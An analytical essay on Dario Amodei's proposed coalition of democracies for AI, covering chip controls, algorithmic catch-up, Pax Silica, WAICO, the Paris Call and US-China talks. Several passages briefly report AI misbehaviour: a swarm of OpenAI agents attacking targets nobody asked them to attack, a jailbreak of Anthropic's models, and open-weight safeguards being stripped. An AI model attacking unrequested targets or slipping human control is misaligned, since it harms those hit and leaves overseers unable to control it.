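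Amodei doesn't explain what would happen if a leading member later dropped its safeguards, and his promise that each nation keeps full authority over its own affairs makes it hard to see who would intervene. Bengio proposed giving several democracies AI of comparable power, so that the others could balance one that failed. Sharing chips would help with that, but Amodei does not propose sharing the models themselves, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies.

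### Whether denying chips preserves a lead

Amodei says American export controls played a major part in the country's lead over China. In its scenarios for US-Chinese competition in 2028, Anthropic called compute, the computing power for training and running models, "the most important ingredient" of frontier AI. Democracies have much more of it, so they mostly need to avoid squandering the advantage.

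On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had generally been too high.

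Better methods help whoever is behind, because they reduce the compute needed to match a level others have already reached. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times in an earlier study covering 2012 to 2023.

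Suppose the leader trains a model with R times as much compute as its rival can use, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. If the rival's compute stays the same and it learns new methods as they appear, it will match the leader's present model after log R / log g years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay for a rival with a tenth of the compute | Compute advantage needed for a three-year delay |
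|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 27 times |
| 6 times | 15 months | 216 times |
| 16 times | 10 months | about 4,100 times |
| 60 times | 7 months | 216,000 times |

The delay would be longer if the rival had to discover the methods itself, and shorter if its supply of chips grew. A tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of six to fifteen months at any of the more recent rates. That could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it is well short of the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen.

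The best reply is that finding better methods also takes compute. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. A country short of chips would then fall behind in methods too, unless it could copy them.

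Their model assumes that AI cannot improve itself ever faster without more chips. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Those models also run on chips, so a shortage would still slow progress, but nobody knows by how much.

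Copying is the larger problem for the coalition. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. The chairmen concluded that the US could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. In September an American developer had reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu was already on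 the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it.

This doesn't prove that chip controls failed, because Chinese models might be even better if their developers could buy any chip they wanted. The chairmen also attribute much of China's apparent progress to extraction, which chip controls were never designed to stop. But denying chips protects a lead only if companies can also prevent others from copying their models. Amodei asks for strong security around model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a competitor who collects a model's answers doesn't need to steal those files.

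### Benefits as an attraction

Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Members would get chips, faster access to AI's economic benefits and protection against hostile AI. Similarly, the older concert was supposed to attract reformers with tariff-free trade. If AI becomes as valuable as Amodei expects, his coalition would have far more to offer than the concert did.

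But China offers an alternative that does not require governments to give up repression. Even American companies have been using Chinese models. The congressional investigation looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that such models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems, and because the US had no open-weight rival at the price and performance customers wanted. A government in Africa or South-East Asia has the same reasons to choose them, and less reason to worry about Washington's opinion. China also leads its own organisation for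 AI cooperation, WAICO.

China's offer may get worse. The chairmen noted that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports followed by lasting dependence. A coalition that promised reliable access could exploit fears of such restrictions and dependence. But it would have to include poorer countries in that promise, and Amodei says little about them beyond hoping that coordination could help bring AI's benefits to the developing world.

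His plan also involves a trade-off that he doesn't discuss. The harder the coalition works to attract undemocratic governments, the more tempted it will be to relax its standards on repression. But if it keeps those standards high, governments that depend on surveillance to stay in power will see membership as a threat, whatever the economic benefits.

### Catastrophic risks outside the coalition

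Amodei argues that safety rules will work better, and burden companies less, if countries coordinate them. At home he wants independent testers to check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A coalition could apply compatible tests across many countries and let regulators learn from each other.

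Within days, Jordan Ryan replied in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, that these dangers do not stop at members' borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people everywhere, as would a system that escaped human control. Ryan argued that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, which a closed group can't easily supply. Verification requires inspectors to see what is happening wherever the danger lies, including in rival countries. Legitimacy matters because governments are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write.

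Ryan found the omission odd because Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons so often. The nuclear age produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. Ryan proposed a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI and wanted the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards. Ryan also proposed a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

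The Zhipu model supports Ryan's argument. If someone outside the coalition releases the weights of a model with advanced hacking skills, users can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, and the coalition's tests will not have applied to it. But broad agreements are hard to reach. Ryan acknowledged that countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and took this as a reason to start early. It is also a reason for democracies to adopt common tests in the meantime. They can pursue both a broad agreement and common tests unless the coalition's efforts to deny China technology make it unwilling to accept inspectors.

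In *The Hopium Wars*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024) had raised a more basic objection to the 2024 version. He predicted that an entente would provoke China into racing as well, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. They would be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Tegmark thought companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the race a "suicide race" because both sides would lose if either finished.

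Tegmark proposed instead that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control, but could not deploy AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. Once the United States and China each had such standards, they would have reason to align them and press other countries to follow. The plan relies on both governments believing that loss of control is a serious danger. If one of them fears dictatorship by a rival more than losing control of its own AI, it will keep developing AGI. A reader who replied to Tegmark identified how the two risks compare as the crux of the dispute.

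Amodei's June proposal partly meets the objection, since it would let a government block a model that failed a test for loss of control. But it concentrates on blocking deployment, and a dangerous system could cause harm while its developer was still training or testing it. By September he had moved closer to Tegmark on speed. He wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly, citing the acceleration in research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

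In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic did adopt a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These are small steps for a company that an independent monitoring group estimated was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

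A lead over China is supposed to let democracies slow down safely, so the length of the lead limits how long they can slow down alone. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead in cybersecurity is under six months, a one-sided delay of a year or two would use it up, although an American slowdown would also hold back any Chinese developers who depend on copying American models. Amodei now wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He has not explained why China would accept limits on its AI from the countries that are denying it chips.

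## Who may belong: the membership test and the groups formed by 2026

Amodei also made his case to heads of government in person. On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, France, about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a closed lunch. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. According to a source quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, chip and component trade that excludes China, and countering AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compared the proposed coalition to "a kind of NATO for AI", although the reported proposals did not include a mutual defence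 pledge.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. His description does not exclude China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited in The Logic (Hemmadi, 2026). Carney once chaired the Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies and a few others. Members carry out its standards through their own laws. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia belong to it because of their economic weight, so an AI body on the same model would have to include China.

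Yet Carney also agreed that the United States could lead the kind of coalition Amodei and Hassabis wanted, according to The Next Web's sources. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, came away thinking there was a consensus on aligning standards "between the democracies". The leaders had evidently not decided who would belong.

The closest thing to a democratic club was a platform the French president announced in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026). Through it, "a number of democracies" would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. None of the G7 summit's nine declarations was devoted to frontier models, and the one on digital policy concerned children's safety online. However, the leaders promised to have financial authorities, regulators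 and cybersecurity experts study what advanced models could do to financial stability, productivity and jobs, as Nieuws.nl's *G7-leiders zetten in op gezamenlijke aanpak van risico's rond AI* (2026) reported. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The US government had cut foreigners off from two of those models the week before.

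### From Évian to the Paris Call

The follow-up has been modest. In October the Japanese finance minister said the G7 intended to hold exercises on AI risks in finance, but EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported no date for them. On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most by video, to agree on a "Paris Call" that cites the Évian meeting as part of its groundwork.

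The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That would cover the period before deployment, which Amodei's proposed power to block deployment comes too late to address. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

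The signatories are a strange group for a project that began as cooperation between democracies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day. Bahrain is a monarchy that Freedom House rates "not free". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That would move the project further from a club of democracies, because China and Russia both belong to the G20.

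### Pax Silica

The most developed American-led group is Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates. It aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and seven founders: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India in February.

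Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). American officials speak of 24 countries, although one member is the EU. France had at first opposed EU participation. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. By August the original declaration had 25 signatories.

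Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE are not democracies. Singapore holds regular elections, but one party has won all of them since independence. El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025, so President Bukele can keep running for re-election. Supply chains explain this membership much better than political systems do. The Netherlands makes the chip-printing machines, Kazakhstan has minerals, the Gulf states have energy and capital, and Panama has the canal and its ports.

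Pax Silica therefore fixes the T-12's most awkward omission, the Netherlands, by dropping the democratic condition. Its declaration is non-binding, so it isn't an alliance either. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, called it "very flexible" in IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). His examples of its work were a $50 million package for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an industrial zone in the Philippines. He described AI as a source of growth rather than something to constrain, so the group is unlikely to adopt the safety rules and limits on repression that Amodei wants.

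Officials and experts at a closed discussion in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, doubted the value of Pax Silica even as an economic club. Several asked what it had to offer without a public roadmap. They also reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about continued access to American frontier models, which Pax Silica did not guarantee.

### WAICO and the American letter

China's organisation has grown faster. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later it had 38 members, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Chinese officials present WAICO as a way for countries to build their own AI capability rather than an exclusive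 club. No Western country signed in July, and few African countries did. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models.

WAICO resembles the counter-bloc that critics of the original concert had feared, but there was no coalition of democracies to provoke it when Li proposed it. His proposal came five months before Pax Silica began and almost a year before Amodei's essay. China had already launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed respect for national sovereignty, in October 2023. The American chip controls of October 2022 are a likelier provocation, since they gave China a grievance and a reason to find partners elsewhere. Even without them, China would have had ordinary reasons to want influence over AI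 rules and customers for its models, so something like WAICO would probably have formed anyway.

American policy has more effect on how exclusive the two groups become. Kazakhstan belongs to both, but in August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the countries that had signed the June statement on AI. The draft warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not mention China or WAICO. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

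The letter can't have caused WAICO's rapid growth, because the department had not sent it when the nine new members joined. But sending it would make the old fear more realistic. Countries that depend on China for trade and on the United States for chips can belong to two loose groups with few drawbacks. If Washington makes them choose, some will choose China, and both groups will become more like blocs.

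### Five hard cases

The earlier proposals would have sorted countries quite differently. The table applies their membership terms to five countries, using the categories in the 2026 reports of Freedom House and V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem divides countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. A liberal democracy has strong courts and checks on the executive as well as fair elections.

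| | United States | India | Israel | Taiwan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Free | Partly free | Free | Free | Not free |
| V-Dem | Electoral democracy | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Liberal democracy | Closed autocracy |
| Daalder and Lindsay's test | Doubtful | Passed in 2004, doubtful now | Passed in 2004, doubtful now | Passes | Fails |
| Princeton charter | Could sign | Could sign | Could sign | Meets the terms, but few states recognise it | Could not sign without multiparty elections |
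| T-12 | Founder | Founder | Founder | Possible later member | Fails |
| Amodei's standard | Must change its surveillance laws | Needs safeguards | Needs safeguards | Strong candidate | Possible later, with safeguards |
| Pax Silica | Founder | Member | Founder | Separate statement | Member |

Taiwan does best on the political tests, but it is the only one of the five outside Pax Silica, even though the group's members depend heavily on Taiwanese chips. It endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement. The UAE does worst and is a full member. Membership has depended more on diplomatic recognition and usefulness than on democratic institutions.

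Freedom House puts India in its middle category, while V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. A membership committee could therefore admit or exclude the world's most populous country by choosing one index over the other. Under the Princeton charter India could simply sign, but that would only postpone the dispute over whether it qualifies.

The American case is more damaging to the idea of a democratic coalition, because every version of the idea relies on the United States. Daalder and Lindsay would admit only countries where a return to autocracy is practically unthinkable. V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy, so including it would at least need justification. It would also have trouble meeting a strict reading of the T-12's condition that members be committed to liberal democracy.

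Israel's "free" rating in the table doesn't cover Palestinians living under Israeli control in the West Bank and Gaza, which Freedom House rates separately. Amodei's standard could cover them if its safeguards applied wherever a government uses AI, but he hasn't said whether they would or whether they would protect only a government's own citizens.

His approach offers a possible way to deal with the UAE. The UAE could in principle join later as a less aligned member and earn access to chips by accepting limits on AI surveillance. But Pax Silica has already admitted it without waiting for elections or a change of political system, which leaves a future coalition with less to bargain with.

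### The American restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, five days before the lunch in Évian, the US government gave its partners a reason to doubt any promise of access when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most advanced models. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the order barred non-Americans from using them inside or outside the United States. The government cited national security and made no exception for allies. The Next Web linked the decision to a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

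Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The models stayed offline until the government lifted the controls later that summer, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington research institute.

The government may have had a good reason to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and Amodei himself wants governments to have that power. But nationality is a poor measure of danger, and the order gave allies no benefit from their status because it treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Chinese military laboratory. Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". He also compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial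 crisis*.

This weakens the main incentive in Amodei's plan, because one government can withdraw many of the benefits without consulting the other members. The "trusted partners" scheme would help only if it limited the White House's power to change the list overnight, for example by requiring notice and a joint review before a partner is cut off. Agreeing in advance on how to handle emergencies would also be safer, because allies running a dangerous model need to know why they should switch it off.

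### Cooperation among middle powers

Some governments would rather reduce their dependence than negotiate better terms for it. Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China that have significant economic or technical strength.

Brookings set out a more detailed version in September, built around Europe, Japan and South Korea. These middle powers would pool expensive things such as computing capacity and some model training, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways. In those fields buyers care about security and legal control as well as price, and the three partners already have strong manufacturers. The plan does not propose that they match the two leaders. Five American companies expect to spend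 more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, while a European tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money.

Governments would support the effort mainly as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing even a small share would give suppliers a dependable market. Membership would be open to whoever contributes money, data, energy, technology or orders, and members would get rights to the shared results in return. A supermajority would approve large allocations so that no single member could block them. The contribution rule is more practical than a democracy test because other members can see whether a government has paid or placed its orders. However, it would not exclude a rich autocracy unless members added a political condition.

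The plan would take years and probably several hundred billion dollars, far more than current European and national funds can supply. It also would not end American control over the hardware. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings recommends as a starting point, has 44 investors but plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. American companies, in turn, need European lithography machines and Korean memory chips, though Brookings advises against using those products as threats. Even so, the draft American letter could deter the project, because its objection to "duplicative" initiatives is broad enough to cover cooperation unrelated to China.

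I expect such a programme would give the middle powers a useful fallback but not independence. They could keep essential services running on their own systems or open models through another cut-off like the one in June, but they would still want the best American models for most difficult work.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Direct negotiation has no membership test. The United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds roughly 15 percent, according to a UN scientific panel's report that Tanner and colleagues summarised. An agreement between the two would therefore cover far more frontier development than one among all other countries.

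The US and Chinese leaders have moved quickly by diplomatic standards. President Trump visited China in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. After another summit in September, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke described both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) but found no details of the guardrails. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions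 made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

So far the talks have produced a way to communicate and some shared language. An incident channel is still valuable because, if an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company during an American test, officials would need to explain quickly that it was an accident. A coalition of democracies could do this for its members only if it had its own line to Beijing.

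Other countries have little say in what the two governments decide. Carney met Xi on 17 November. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called for governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), he proposed methods of monitoring and sharing lessons from incidents. The Canadian summary of his meeting with Xi included a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable.
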